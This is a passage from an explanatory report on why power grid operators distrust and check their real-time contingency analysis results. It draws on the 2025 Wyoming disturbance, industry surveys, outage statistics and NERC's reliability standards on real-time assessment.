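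If RC West had believed its results, it could have ordered PacifiCorp to wait, and this cascade would not have happened. In that sense distrust was a cause. But several other changes would probably have prevented the cascade too. PacifiCorp could have reduced wind output far enough before switching, or told RC West about the setpoint. A better model with working alarms would have shown PacifiCorp the danger directly.

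RC West's distrust is also hard to separate from its lack of information. Its staff doubted the solution because RTCA had a history of unsolved contingencies and because the solution didn't fit what they knew about the scheme. A phone call about the setpoint would have removed the second reason and might have been enough to overcome the first. But if RTCA had been reliable in that area, the staff might have asked PacifiCorp why the scheme was tripping nothing. The missing notice probably mattered at least as much as the 64 earlier cases.

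RC West's inaction has another possible explanation. It expected PacifiCorp to cut wind before switching, so it could have accepted the low voltages as real under present conditions and still assumed that the cut would remove them. WECC reports both this expectation and the loss of confidence, but does not say how much each contributed.

The evidence for the loss of confidence is better than anything from 2003 or 2011, though it has limits. WECC and NERC collected data from the companies and met them in person, but they held the meetings about what had allowed the event in January 2026. By then everyone knew the outcome, and it is more comfortable to blame an unreliable program than to admit failing to ask a question. It should be possible to confirm the unsolved contingencies and the request for an offline study from RC West's logs. The doubts of RC West's staff are harder to check because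 the report does not quote any of them on the subject.

Shorter accounts of the inquiry do not mention operators' distrust. WECC's slides of 9 June list a failure to resolve persistent RTCA issues, as do the August meeting slides of WIRAB (2026), an advisory body for the western states and provinces. Bleizeffer's article emphasizes miscommunication and inadequate procedures. These accounts are compatible with the full report, in which distrust matters because it removed the last check on mistakes made elsewhere.

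### What the companies undertook to change

On 13 November, PacifiCorp's preparations went ahead while RC West checked its results. RC West's most direct remedy limits how long a doubtful result can stay unresolved. Under its revised procedure, if staff cannot resolve a contingency that does not converge, or a violation they believe to be invalid, within 15 minutes, they must declare an insecure operating state and begin mitigation. Load shedding becomes an option only after that declaration.

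The rule might have prevented the disturbance. According to WECC's account, the first low-voltage results came before the 12:20 call, so the 15 minutes would have run out by 12:35, at least eight minutes before the switching. But much would have depended on what counts as resolved. The engineer's study solved, and control room staff in a hurry might have accepted that as a resolution despite the engineer's doubts.

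Declaring an insecure state whenever an offline study lasts more than 15 minutes could also be expensive. WECC does not say how long the offline studies of the 64 earlier cases took. If a quarter of them had lasted more than 15 minutes, RC West would have declared an insecure state 16 times in two months when nothing was wrong, and each time it might have had to pay for redispatch or cancel an outage. Operators could then start to distrust the declarations too.

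The rule therefore depends on a second remedy, a periodic review of the notes that operators attach to invalid violations and unsolved contingencies, with a record of any work done to fix persistent problems. RC West also plans to list acceptable ways to get a difficult case to solve. The list should explain how each method affects the solution and the model.

Other changes deal with the scheme and the delayed outage. RC West will now issue its highest-priority alarm for certain changes in a scheme's status, and it plans to study requests to arm or disarm a major scheme. It also plans to restudy outages that move far enough from their scheduled time, such as by a 30-minute delay. SPP wants live data on the scheme's status and arming thresholds. It is also considering a tool that would show how much power the area can safely export with the scheme on and off.

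PacifiCorp committed to running offline studies of all planned switching on critical lines shortly before the work. It will look more closely at any study that diverges or comes near a limit, even if the study shows no violation. It also plans to check generator curves against manufacturers' data and field tests, audit its alarm settings, and write procedures for switching when its modelling tools are impaired. It intends to stop relying on manually raised arming limits. The offline studies will be an independent check on RTCA only if they don't use the same wrong generator data.

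WECC advises using additional offline tools to confirm real-time results and making conservative decisions when RTCA results disagree. That advice would have applied on 13 November only if the control rooms had known their results disagreed. They phoned one another repeatedly that morning about the 115 kV overload but did not compare their voltage results for the 500 kV line.

The inquiry was not a compliance review, which WECC leaves to its oversight team. Bleizeffer reported that the Wyoming Public Service Commission had called Rocky Mountain Power, PacifiCorp's business in the state, to a hearing on 15 July 2026 about the event and the report. *The Wyoming Disturbance* (2026), a guest post on the climate-sceptic blog Watts Up With That?, questions whether wind and batteries helped the grid recover, a question that has no bearing on how the control rooms interpreted their RTCA results.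 WECC plans to visit the reliability coordinators and PacifiCorp in late 2026 to see what they have improved.

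## Surveys, outage records and control room audits

The 64 unsolved contingencies that preceded the Wyoming disturbance became public only because a cascade followed and WECC investigated it. Other control rooms may have had as many without a blackout. Evidence about those control rooms comes from surveys and interviews, mandatory failure reports, and visits by regulators' staff. These sources cover ordinary days as well as disastrous ones, but most of the people who compiled them wanted to know whether control rooms had working tools, and few asked whether operators believed the results.

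### What operators and engineers reported

The Task Force that investigated the 2003 blackout recommended that NERC evaluate the real-time tools that control rooms use. NERC set up a Real-time Tools Best Practices Task Force, which spent three years gathering facts, largely through a questionnaire to the industry. NERC's *Real-Time Tools Survey Analysis and Recommendations, Final Report* (2008) calls the questionnaire the most comprehensive survey of the industry's practices ever conducted.

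The task force wanted every control room to have continuous access to accurate information in a form that operators could quickly understand and act on. This goal is separate from whether operators would believe the information. NERC's *Standards Authorization Request Justification* (2015) lists the task force's first recommendation, which was to make five tools mandatory: alarms, telemetry, the topology processor, the state estimator and contingency analysis. The task force also asked for criteria for choosing contingencies, power-flow simulations an hour ahead, and a real-time figure for how much load operators could shed in an emergency.

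Another group of recommendations would have set a minimum availability for alarms, the topology processor, the estimator and contingency analysis, with a solution quality requirement for the last two. To comply, every control room would have had to measure how often its tools worked and how good their solutions were. In 2015 NERC's drafting team instead proposed notifying operators when a tool fails and indicating the quality of its results. That helps the operator on shift but doesn't produce a figure for comparing companies. At a technical conference that June, industry participants agreed that the availability and information quality problems from the 2008 report were still relevant.

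For *Perspectives on Real-Time Grid Operating Technologies to Manage Reliability*, Whitely, Isenmonger and Eto (2013) interviewed staff, mostly grid operators, operating engineers and their managers, at 11 organisations in western North America. They found that operators sometimes do not rely on state estimation and RTCA because they believe the results give no useful guidance. The reasons were known errors in the network model, wrong topology, and a lack of live data from neighbouring grids.

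Remedial action schemes were the main example of a model error. If RTCA leaves out a scheme that operators know is in operation, they know the list of violations is wrong and turn to direct measurements on the SCADA displays. RC West's staff drew a similar inference in 2025, but the scheme really was off. Direct measurements are also a poor substitute for RTCA because they cannot show post-contingency violations.

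Some of the topology errors came from switches without telemetry. Unless someone enters the position of such a switch by hand, it defaults to closed in the model.

Companies sometimes knowingly accept a wrong model. One large organisation was about to bring a new project into service, but the next update of its network model was months away. Delaying the project would have brought large fines under a power-purchase agreement, so management let it start without the update. The real-time analysis was wrong until the new model arrived, and operators who doubted it during that time were right. The California Independent System Operator did not let anyone energise new equipment until the equipment was in its model, which typically meant waiting for a quarterly update.

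Whitely and colleagues also met operators who believed, perhaps correctly, that they did not need the tools. Staff at one small transmission company said they would install a network model and the analysis programs if forced to, but saw little use for them because they knew their grid well and it had few possible configurations. A 20-line network has 190 possible two-line outages, while a 200-line network has 19,900. Whitely and colleagues could not say at what size an operator's own knowledge stops being enough. Some smaller control rooms had no working state estimator or RTCA, so a survey that counted them as non-users would not be measuring distrust.

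The interviewers wrote that, for larger grids, RTCA results are "worthless and ignored" if the modelling is imperfect, and that many organisations fell short of the data quality needed to make the tool useful. This is the most direct statement that operators routinely disregard RTCA, but no figures support it. The 11 organisations were not a representative sample, two of them were generating companies, and the interviewers did not verify what they were told. The interviews do make it likely that the doubts at RC West were not unique to one control room. They cannot show how many control rooms share those doubts, or how often operators who doubt a result dismiss it without checking. RC West's staff had doubts but asked for an offline study.

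A different weakness of larger surveys is that respondents may not know the answers. NASPI, an industry group that promotes the use of phasor measurements, received 46 usable responses to its *CRSTT SE Survey* (2017) about state estimators. The organisers' first conclusion was that too many of the answers were "I don't know". Those questions concerned the software and its inputs. Questions about trust would be even harder to answer, since an engineer who maintains the estimator may not know how often the night shift dismisses its results.

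### How often the tools are missing

When a control room loses its EMS, the company may have to file a report under NERC's event-reporting standard, EOP-004, or on the US Department of Energy's form OE-417. NERC counted 103 reported losses of state estimation or RTCA from 2018 to 2020, or about 34 a year. These made up 47% of all reported EMS failures, which therefore totaled about 219, or 73 a year.

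Such failures are rare in any one control room. If the 34 a year are spread evenly over the 180 transmission operators and 18 reliability coordinators that Anderson and colleagues counted, each organisation reports one about every six years. Even if every failure lasted three hours, each organisation would be without the tools for only about 0.006% of the time, which could hardly explain routine distrust.

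But companies do not have to report every brief failure. A program that runs every five minutes runs 288 times a day. If 99% of those runs solve, about three fail each day, or roughly 1,050 a year. When the next run succeeds, the operator has lost only five minutes, and NERC never counts the failure. By comparison, the 37-minute estimator failure that NERC described in 2015 would have spanned about seven runs. An operator could therefore see the estimator fail every day for years even if the company had no outages to report.

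A tool that solves on nearly every run may still deserve doubt and have a poor reputation with operators. If model errors produced false violations for one in a thousand of the 9,000 contingencies in a large western run, the operator would see nine false violations after every successful run.

Outage counts miss problems in programs that are still running, as the Wyoming case shows. Before the cascade, RC West's RTCA had failed on individual contingencies for two months, and PacifiCorp's had run with missing reactive limits and a disabled voltage alarm, but neither program was down. The counts also depend on how diligently companies report outages, and Calhoun and Thiry closed their 2021 presentation with a reminder to keep reporting. A rise from one year to the next could mean worse software or more careful reporting.

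A 2021 joint review looked at what control rooms do when their tools fail. FERC, the federal commission that regulates interstate electricity transmission, carried it out with NERC and NERC's regional bodies. Their staff visited nine reliability coordinators and transmission operators, about one in 20 of the organisations that Anderson and colleagues counted. They asked how each control room performs a Real-time Assessment, measures the quality of its data and its confidence in its tools, and responds to tool failures.

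Many of the questions concern problems that contributed to past blackouts. The reviewers asked how a control room tells a data fault from a model fault, and how it recognises readings that have stopped updating. Where the planned backup is the reliability coordinator's RTCA, they asked whether the coordinator has the control room's whole model and runs all its contingencies, and what happens if the data link between them has failed too. They also asked what a control room expects its neighbours to do when it tells them that its tools are down, and whether the neighbours know what is expected. In 2011 Western had not told its neighbours that its tools were down.

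The review team found good practices in all seven areas it examined, from data quality to software upgrades. It recommended that companies give operators procedures and measures for judging how inaccurate data affect the results, and that they check readings against redundant data. Backup plans should be feasible and accurate, and staff should train on them. Calhoun and Thiry suggest a fixed criterion for starting the backup assessment, such as 10 or 15 minutes, which would be two or three failed runs on a five-minute cycle.

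A fixed time limit works well when a program stops, because everyone can see when the clock should start. When a result is doubtful, the clock can start only once someone decides that it is. RC West's new procedure also sets a limit for results the operator does not believe, allowing 15 minutes to resolve a suspect violation.

The review also treated confidence mainly as something a company can measure from its data. Even if 98% of the readings in a control room have good quality flags, the other 2% might all be at the one substation where the operator needs an accurate result. And in the estimator failures NERC described in 2018, the readings that did not fit the model had good quality flags, so a measure based on flags would have given no warning.

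Nine visits can establish what procedures and backups those control rooms had. They are less suited to finding out whether operators follow the procedures or ignore RTCA on a busy night, because few people would tell staff from two bodies that enforce the rules that RTCA was being ignored. Whitely and colleagues had no role in compliance and had promised not to attribute anything to their interviewees, which may be one reason they heard franker accounts of distrust.

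### Contingencies switched off or left unsolved

RTCA can also keep running while omitting some contingencies. NERC's *Back Office EMS Support Tools Impact Real-Time Situational Awareness*, published in June 2018, describes a transmission operator that learned of such a fault when its reliability coordinator phoned about a particular contingency. The transmission operator's display showed a valid time stamp for the state estimator's solution but lacked results for some contingencies. Staff then discovered that half of the contingency lists were disabled.

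An engineer had disabled the contingency lists by accident. While running a study away from the control room, the engineer opened the contingency list in a new window, which belonged to the live system instead of the study copy. One user at a time could lock the live case, and the software would then warn anyone else who tried to change it. Nobody had locked it that day, so the engineer's changes went into the live program without a warning. The EMS also had no alarm for disabled lists, so staff had to go through saved snapshots to find out when the problem had begun.

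Operators would find this fault hard to notice, because a short list of violations normally means the grid is in good condition. If only one contingency was harmful that day and the lists were of equal length, there was an even chance that RTCA would not test it. The operators had believed an incomplete result, and they discovered the fault because they took an outside call seriously, which FirstEnergy's operators had failed to do in 2003.

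The company trained its staff to keep the live case locked. NERC adds that its regional bodies had seen similar events, in which a study or simulation tool interfered with the live system, but does not say how many. Its advice includes separate test systems, read-only access for studies, and coloured borders that distinguish live windows from study windows. It also tells companies to check for disabled features whenever the reliability coordinator sees something they do not.

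Staff may also disable a contingency on purpose, since this is an easy way to clear a false violation that appears every day. The tool then stops warning about that contingency even after conditions change, and the next shift may not know that someone disabled it. Neither an outage record nor a list of violations that operators ignored would show this.

Texas RE asked about this practice after the 2011 blackout. In the letter *2011 Southwest Blackout Recommendations*, Henry (2012) asked a committee of ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, for each transmission operator's procedures. The request covered what staff did when a contingency failed to solve and how they documented the reason, how they removed or disabled a contingency, and whom they told when RTCA failed or two control rooms got different results. WECC asked similar questions about Wyoming 13 years later.

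The answers in Texas RE's *Final Draft Report to NERC on the Follow-Up Actions* (2012) were much less specific. ERCOT ran RTCA for the whole Texas grid, and the larger local control centres had their own state estimators and RTCA. The reply to the question about tools did not explain how anyone documented or disabled an unsolved contingency. Texas RE said it would seek more feedback on subjects including contingencies that fail to converge and the notifications that should follow. The control centres may have had procedures that the draft left out, since it condensed replies from many organisations.

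In answer to another question, the draft says ERCOT's method for setting limits called for an investigation whenever RTCA had an unsolved or divergent contingency, in case it pointed to a limit that protected the whole region. The same applied if RTCA predicted a loading above 125% of an emergency rating, or voltages below 90% at three or more related facilities. The written rule doesn't show how thoroughly staff carried it out. If they had one unsolved contingency a day, as RC West did before the Wyoming disturbance, and every investigation found nothing, the investigations could become routine.

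Texas RE also found it "somewhat unclear" how consistently the plans for acting after a contingency took account of relay settings, a weakness that had contributed to the 2011 blackout. The Texas control centres proposed a process for confirming relay settings when writing such plans. The draft does not identify a Texas plan that would have failed, but evidently others besides the Imperial Irrigation District had assumed that operators would have time to act before the relays operated.

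### What no one counts

None of these sources reports the rate of nuisance violations or what operators did about each one. The closest figure is WECC's count of unsolved contingencies, which covers only two months in one area. Even a good count of false violations would not be enough to judge the operators. The following invented example compares two control rooms that have the same number of violations, 90% of them false.

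| | First control room | Second control room |
|---|---|---|
| False violations | 900 | 900 |
| True violations | 100 | 100 |
| False violations dismissed | 880 | 810 |
| True violations dismissed | 20 | 90 |
| Total dismissed | 900 | 900 |

Operators in both control rooms dismiss 90% of the violations RTCA reports. In the first room they act on 80 of the 100 true violations, while in the second they act on only 10 and seem to dismiss violations whether or not they are true. To tell the two rooms apart, someone would have to check whether each violation was true and compare that with what the operator did.

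RTCA's predictions are difficult to check because most of the outages it simulates never happen. As a partial solution, Whitely and colleagues recommend comparing the predictions with the contingencies that do occur. Suppose RTCA predicts that lines 2 and 3 will carry 90 MW each if line 1 trips. When line 1 does trip, the meters read 105 and 75 MW. The total matches the prediction but the split between the lines does not, so staff should look for an error in the impedances. The check works for any line that trips, even if RTCA predicted no violation, so staff could use it on many ordinary days as well as the few that end in a blackout.

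Comparing predictions with meter readings after a trip would not settle every case. The readings do not test the ratings, and if the operator reduced the flow before the line tripped, the original prediction no longer applies. For predicted violations whose contingency never occurs, an engineer would have to rely on an offline study, which may contain the same model errors.

Alarm logs, saved cases and operators' notes already contain some of the necessary information. If RC West's planned reviews of its notes also covered what the operator did, why, and what a later check found, they could show whether its staff distrust the results that are wrong. But companies have a reason not to keep such a record, and a stronger reason not to share it, because any true violation that an operator dismissed could become evidence against them. Whitely and colleagues found that some companies were already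 reluctant to exchange ordinary operating data, partly because they feared compliance violations and having their data used against them in disputes.

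## What the reliability standards require

Companies worry about violating NERC's reliability standards, which become binding in the United States once FERC approves them. Four of the standards cover the assessments that operators usually make with state estimation and RTCA. Their drafters assumed that operators will act on accurate results if they know how good those results are.

| Standard | Applies to | Main duties |
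|---|---|---|
| TOP-001 | Transmission operators | Assess the grid at least every 30 minutes, and start a plan when a limit is exceeded |
| IRO-008 | Reliability coordinators | Assess the grid at least every 30 minutes, and respond when a limit is exceeded |
| TOP-010 | Transmission operators and, in part, the bodies that balance generation and load | Have procedures for data and analysis quality, and a monitor for alarm failures |
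| IRO-018 | Reliability coordinators | The same as TOP-010 |

### The Real-time Assessment

NERC defines a Real-time Assessment as "an evaluation of system conditions using Real-time data". It must cover both the present state of the grid and its state after possible contingencies. NERC's *Real-time Assessment* (2017), a guide to complying with the 30-minute rule, lists the inputs an assessment must reflect. They include load, generator output, line and generator outages, power exchanged with neighbours, equipment ratings, any identified limits on phase angles and equipment, and the "known" status of protection systems and remedial action schemes.

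The definition covers a scheme's status only if it is "known". Before the Wyoming disturbance, RC West did not know that PacifiCorp had disarmed its scheme, so RC West's assessment could have reflected every known status and still been wrong. A fuller definition that Alberta's grid operator plans for January 2028 adds the "functions, and limitations" of these schemes but keeps the word "known", according to AESO's *Future Effective Consolidated Authoritative Document Glossary* (2026).

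NERC standard TOP-001-6, *Transmission Operations*, requires each transmission operator to ensure that an assessment takes place at least once every 30 minutes. That interval can be too long. In 2003 the Ohio grid was insecure for 27 minutes before the Hanna–Juniper line tripped. A control room that assessed the grid at 15:04 and again at 15:34 would have met today's rule but missed the whole insecure period before the trip.

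When an assessment shows that the grid exceeds a System Operating Limit, the transmission operator must start its plan for getting back within the limit. The reliability coordinator's methodology determines what counts as exceeding one. If two organisations have different limits for the same equipment, the transmission operator must use the stricter one. In 2003 this rule would have settled the disagreement over the Sammis–Star line in favour of PJM's 1,076 MVA. But it covers only limits, so RC West and PacifiCorp could not have used it to decide which of their two calculated voltages to believe.

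### What counts as an assessment

The standards do not mandate contingency analysis software, and NERC lets each company choose its method, accepting several alternatives to RTCA. A small transmission operator may calculate outside its EMS how much flow each outage would shift onto other lines, or compare live flows with limits an engineer calculated in advance. A company may also run an offline study, or rely on another organisation's results if its own operators can see those results or will hear about any danger. Whatever the method, the conditions it assumes must "sufficiently match" those on the real grid, but NERC does not define "sufficiently".

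A company may reuse an earlier result if the grid has not changed significantly since. It has to decide in advance what counts as a significant change and how long a result stays usable. Suppose three equal lines, each rated at 100 MW, carry a total of 195 MW. The last valid RTCA run shows that losing one line would load the other two to 97.5% each. If the company ignores changes of less than 5%, it can reuse that result when the total flow reaches 204 MW, although losing a line would now load the others to 102%. A safe tolerance therefore depends on how close the last result was to a limit.

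These examples have some legal weight because compliance staff defer to guidance that NERC has endorsed. The final decision still depends on the facts of each case, and companies may use other methods.

### When the tools stop solving

The guidance includes a scenario in which a control room still receives its readings but its tools no longer produce a solution. Suppose a transmission operator's last good RTCA run finished at 10:00 and the next three runs fail. The next assessment is still due by 10:30.

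The operator phones the reliability coordinator and asks it to keep watching the company's area. If the coordinator's RTCA is solving and matches the actual state of the company's network, the coordinator can do the assessment under a process the two should have agreed on beforehand. Meanwhile, the operator follows present flows and voltages on the SCADA displays. If the coordinator cannot help, an engineer can run an offline study from live readings, or the operator can compare present conditions with the previous day's study. If a substitute assessment is completed at 10:25, the next is due by 10:55.

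If the tools stay down for 30 minutes or more, TOP-001 also requires the company to notify its reliability coordinator and any other organisations it knows are affected. Western's 88-minute failure in 2011 would meet that threshold. Another requirement gives operators the authority to approve planned maintenance of their monitoring tools, so support staff should not take a program out of service without the control room's agreement.

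The 30-minute rule still applies if a control room loses its whole EMS, even though companies have up to two hours to bring their backup arrangements fully into operation. In NERC's *Comments Received 2014-03 TOP IRO* (2014), one respondent argued that companies should have the same two hours to resume assessments. NERC kept the shorter interval, and its guidance suggests sending staff to substations to report instrument readings.

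### Evidence that an assessment took place

When a control room's tools are working, NERC accepts as evidence logs or saved studies that show a valid RTCA solution at least every 30 minutes. If another organisation did the assessment, the company can provide that organisation's logs, along with recordings of the phone calls. For an offline study, it can provide saved cases or notes of when someone completed and reviewed the study.

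NERC also accepts the absence of RTCA failure alarms as evidence that RTCA was available. FirstEnergy's operators made much the same inference in 2003 when their alarms were silent. To guard against that mistake, TOP-010 and IRO-018 now require a monitor that notifies operators when the alarm processor fails and keeps working even if the processor stalls.

A log of solutions proves that the program ran, but not that anyone read the results. The Imperial Irrigation District's log for the afternoon of the 2011 blackout might have satisfied an auditor, even though the district's operators had the RTCA display closed. *Documenting Real-time Assessment Internal Controls* (2020), from ReliabilityFirst, one of NERC's regional bodies, describes the assessment as a "(human) assessment" of what RTCA, the state estimator and other sources provide. On that stricter reading, a solution that nobody looks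 at is not an assessment, but an auditor would need notes, checklists or recordings to tell whether anyone looked.

### Telling operators how good the analysis is

TOP-010 and IRO-018 require one written procedure for data quality and another for analysis quality. Each procedure must contain criteria for judging quality, a way to indicate it, and actions to take when it is poor. For data, the criteria may cover readings that are out of range, have stopped updating, or were entered by hand. The company must show the quality of its data to the system operator, for example with colours or flags on the display.

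Companies must tell their operators when a meter reading is suspect, but their duty to report on the quality of an analysis is weaker. In its *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation for Approval of Proposed Reliability Standards* (2016), NERC told FERC that companies would have to show the quality of an analysis to "operating personnel", a term that includes support staff as well as operators. NERC's 2019 guidance confirms that a company may choose to show it only to support staff, since they sometimes monitor the results. A company therefore need not tell its operators when an RTCA solution is suspect.

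If staff judge a solution invalid, they follow the company's list of actions. They may correct a reading by hand, ask field crews to check an instrument, or look for an error in the model. The 30-minute limit still applies. NERC accepts logs of valid solutions, so an invalid run should not count and the operator needs a substitute. But the company decides what makes a solution valid.

NERC suggests a minor warning when a quality measure is more than two standard deviations from normal and a severe one when it is more than three. If the number of unsolved contingencies followed a normal distribution and each run were independent, then in a program that runs 288 times a day, the number would exceed the upper two-deviation threshold about seven times a day by chance, and the upper three-deviation threshold once every two or three days. Staff could come to ignore these warnings too.

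Thresholds based on a control room's own history also let a bad tool fail more often before triggering a warning. If RTCA usually leaves 2 contingencies unsolved, with a standard deviation of 1, the severe warning comes above 5. If it usually leaves 20 unsolved, with a standard deviation of 5, the warning comes above 35. NERC advises reviewing the method periodically, which would help only if the reviewers asked why the normal figure was so high.

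### Why NERC did not prescribe tools

The inquiry into the 2003 blackout had asked NERC only to "evaluate and adopt" better tools. In 2007 FERC went further, ordering NERC to require a minimum set of tools for reliability coordinators and issuing a similar order for transmission operators. FERC explained that it meant capabilities rather than specific products, which could become obsolete. A year later, NERC's own task force recommended making five tools mandatory.

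NERC started Project 2009-02 to turn these recommendations into requirements for the "functionality, performance, and maintenance" of real-time tools. It paused the project in early 2011 to work on other standards, a few months before the southwestern blackout. The inquiry into that blackout again called for tools that were adequate, operational and run often enough.

By the time work resumed in 2015, NERC had rewritten its operating standards to include the 30-minute assessment. The new drafting team decided not to prescribe tools. In the 2016 petition, NERC argued that the definition of a Real-time Assessment already let companies determine which tools they needed, and that rules should be neutral about technology. A company with a small, simple grid might not need RTCA.

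FERC had already answered part of this argument in 2007, when it said that a rule can require the ability to simulate every important contingency without naming a product, and that it could exempt small grids. NERC replied that its new standards, together with the existing ones, met FERC's concerns in an "equally effective and efficient manner". That claim is reasonable about whether assessments take place, but less convincing about their accuracy, because each company sets its own criteria.

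The industry approved the standards in a ballot in February 2016, and FERC issued its order on them that September. NERC had rated every requirement medium risk, meaning that a violation could impair monitoring but was unlikely to lead to cascading failures. According to NERC's *Revisions to the Violation Risk Factors* (2016), NERC revised the ratings for data quality in response to FERC's order. It did not revise the ratings for quality of analysis, at least for reliability coordinators. The Wyoming disturbance casts doubt on the medium rating, whether or not any company broke the rules, because PacifiCorp's faulty RTCA results contributed directly to a cascade.

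### Acting on a result and believing it

An operator must start a plan when their monitoring or assessment shows that the grid exceeds a limit. An operator who thinks an RTCA violation is false may conclude there is nothing to act on. None of the four standards sets a deadline for deciding whether the violation is real, or requires the operator to compare results with a neighbour or record why they dismissed it. A company can put such steps in its own quality procedure, and RC West's new 15-minute limit is an example.

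NERC could close this gap by requiring operators to act on every reported violation, but that would be expensive. In the earlier example of an outdated line rating, acting on one nuisance violation cost $600 an hour. At that rate, nine at once would cost $5,400 an hour, or about $47 million if they lasted all year.

Penalties can't make operators believe their tools either. In 2014 FERC approved a $12 million settlement with the Imperial Irrigation District over the 2011 blackout. Such a penalty gives a company a reason to keep its displays open and its plans up to date, but it can also make operators more cautious about admitting that they read a warning and disagreed with it.

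### The case for firmer requirements

A minimum solution rate would let regulators compare control rooms and would force the worst ones to repair their models. But staff could easily meet it without fixing the models, by disabling the contingencies that fail to solve. If 9 of 9,000 fail, disabling those nine raises the solution rate from 99.9% to 100%.

Even an accurate solution rate could miss a local problem like RC West's. Suppose its RTCA tested 9,000 contingencies every five minutes, and each of the 64 contingencies that were unsolved before the Wyoming disturbance kept failing for a full day. Over two months, RTCA would still have solved more than 99.98% of its cases. A rule about repeated failures in one area would have been more likely to catch the problem.

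A threshold for model accuracy would address the faults that misled PacifiCorp more directly. For example, regulators could require that 95% of modelled generators have tested reactive limits. PacifiCorp's model would have failed that standard badly. But the other 5% might include the generator that matters most after a particular outage.

The best argument for letting companies choose the method is that grids differ, and each company's engineers know which errors are dangerous on their own. But if companies also choose the measure of quality, they can set a test weak enough for a poor model to pass. A rule that required each company to investigate recurring failures and report how it resolved them would still let engineers choose their methods, while making it harder to leave a known fault unfixed for months. Mandating RTCA would have done little in 2011 or 2025, since the Imperial Irrigation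 District, RC West and PacifiCorp all had it.

Any such rule would have to pass an industry ballot, in which the companies it would bind can vote. Ballots have become harder to pass. According to NERC's draft *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* (2026), 59% of third ballots have failed so far in 2026, compared with 46% before December 2022.

The European Union is more prescriptive about tools. Its guideline on transmission system operation, Regulation (EU) 2017/1485, requires grid operators to run contingency analysis at least every 15 minutes and to keep state estimation available. In Ohio in 2003, a 15-minute cycle would have produced at least one analysis during the 27 minutes before the Hanna–Juniper line tripped.

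### Changes under way

The main pending change to the standards concerns wind farms, solar plants and batteries, which connect to the grid through power electronics. In October 2023, FERC's Order No. 901 directed NERC to account for how these resources behave during disturbances. Some briefly stop supplying current after a fault. If RTCA models them as still running, it can miss the generation lost after a line trip.

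In their request for the drafting project, *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) Order No. 901*, Gibfried, Skeath and Smith (2025) propose revising both TOP-001 and the definition of a Real-time Assessment. Assessments would have to reflect the behaviour of inverter-based plants, individually and together, and the combined effect of small generators on local distribution networks. The request includes no minimum solution rate or threshold for model accuracy.

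NERC must file the new rules with FERC by 4 November 2026, and in August it expected to finish drafting them by October. Control rooms will have to comply later, because FERC has asked for staggered dates that put all the Order No. 901 standards into force well before 2030. According to Texas RE, two related standards on the data companies must supply for their assessments become enforceable on 1 April 2029.

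NERC has also postponed the reviews that standards normally receive after ten years until it has reformed how it writes standards, which it expects to do in the second half of 2027. The delay may affect TOP-010 and IRO-018, the standards on the quality of data and analysis, which date from 2016.

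## How operators check and replace tool results

NERC's standards leave each company to decide when an analysis is good enough and what to use when it isn't. During a shift, that decision often falls to an operator who has a few minutes. The operator can check a doubtful RTCA result against other information, or replace it with an offline study, a chart or a written procedure. Both are normal practice, but either can mislead if it repeats RTCA's errors or the operator's assumptions.

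### Engineers, operators and numbers

Anderson and colleagues wrote the fullest recent description of this work for the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory. They drew on earlier research on operators' decisions, NERC documents, published checklists and screenshots from a training simulator. They mention speaking with one transmission operator but give no figures on how often operators check or reject a result. Their flowcharts show what an expert would do, which may differ from what operators do on real shifts.

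Anderson and colleagues contrast how engineers and operators think. An engineer treats two transformers with the same rating as identical, while an operator who has worked in the field knows each by its sound, its vibration and how hard its crank handle is to turn. Engineers base their decisions on precise numerical results, while operators rely on experience, written procedures and conversations with other people. Engineers also tend to welcome new software, whereas operators are sceptical of it and demand extreme consistency, availability and accuracy. This contrast is based largely on research that Von Meier published in 1999, before assessments every 30 minutes became compulsory, so it may describe today's operators less well.

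The demand for consistency could explain why a tool with a good average record has a poor reputation. An operator can learn to correct for a program that always reads 5% high. A program that is exact on 49 runs and 40% off on the fiftieth has an average error of only 0.8%, but the operator can't tell which run is the bad one and has to check them all.

### The recognition-primed decision model

The psychologist Gary Klein developed the recognition-primed decision model to describe how firefighters make decisions. An experienced firefighter compares a fire with earlier ones, thinks of one plausible response, and imagines carrying it out. If the response seems likely to work, the firefighter does it, and otherwise thinks of another. An engineer or an optimisation program would instead list several options and compare them.

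In *Naturalistic Decision Making in Power Grid Operations*, researchers adapted the model to grid operators with the aim of improving simulator training and testing control room tools. They used cognitive task analysis, which breaks an expert's decision into what the expert notices, infers and does. Greitzer, Podmore and colleagues (2010) describe their study, *Naturalistic Decision Making for Power System Operators*, as the first to apply these ideas to operator training.

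In the version for grid operators, alarms, flows and RTCA results are cues that bring a familiar pattern to mind. For example, an operator might see a post-contingency low voltage near a city on a hot afternoon and recognise a shortage of reactive power. The operator thinks of switching in a capacitor, which will raise the voltage, but in an unusual situation it is hard to estimate by how much. A study program can calculate the increase. If the voltage would still be too low, the operator considers the next remedy, such as raising a generator's voltage setting.

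RTCA can therefore supply both the cue and the test. The operator can act quickly when its result fits a familiar pattern. If the result doesn't fit, either the pattern or the software is wrong, and an operator with 20 years' experience of the pattern may doubt the software first. If this model of decision-making is right, operators will most readily doubt the results that surprise them, which include both RTCA's errors and its correct warnings of dangers they couldn't detect without it.

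### Checks at the operator's desk

An operator can check some readings from the desk, because the power flowing into a bus should equal the power flowing out. If 300 MW arrives and the meters on the outgoing lines read 140, 110 and 20 MW, 30 MW is missing, and the operator looks for a faulty meter or a line the display has left out.

Operators also compare breaker positions with flows. If a breaker appears open while its line carries 90 MW, the reported position is almost certainly wrong, and RTCA may be testing contingencies on the wrong grid topology. A closed breaker on a line with no flow is harder to interpret. The line may be open at the far end, the meter may have failed, or the line may be carrying very little power.

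Operators can check predicted overloads by adding up the flows on parallel lines, as in the Seattle–Renton example. For voltage, Anderson and colleagues give a rule of thumb for when a long line is approaching collapse: 500 MW over 500 miles at 500 kV, 300 MW over 300 miles at 345 kV, 200 MW over 200 miles at 230 kV, or 100 MW over 100 miles at 115 kV. Suppose RTCA fails to solve a contingency that would leave one 200-mile, 230 kV line feeding a town. The failure is probably numerical if the line would carry 60 MW, but the operator should take the possibility of collapse seriously if it would carry 260 MW. The rule can't replace a voltage study, partly because it doesn't account for generators near the town, which may be supporting the voltage or may already be at their limits.

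These checks mostly test the measurements and the network map. A result can pass all of them and still be wrong because of an incorrect line rating, a badly defined contingency or a remedial action scheme that someone has switched off.

### Asking an engineer or a neighbour

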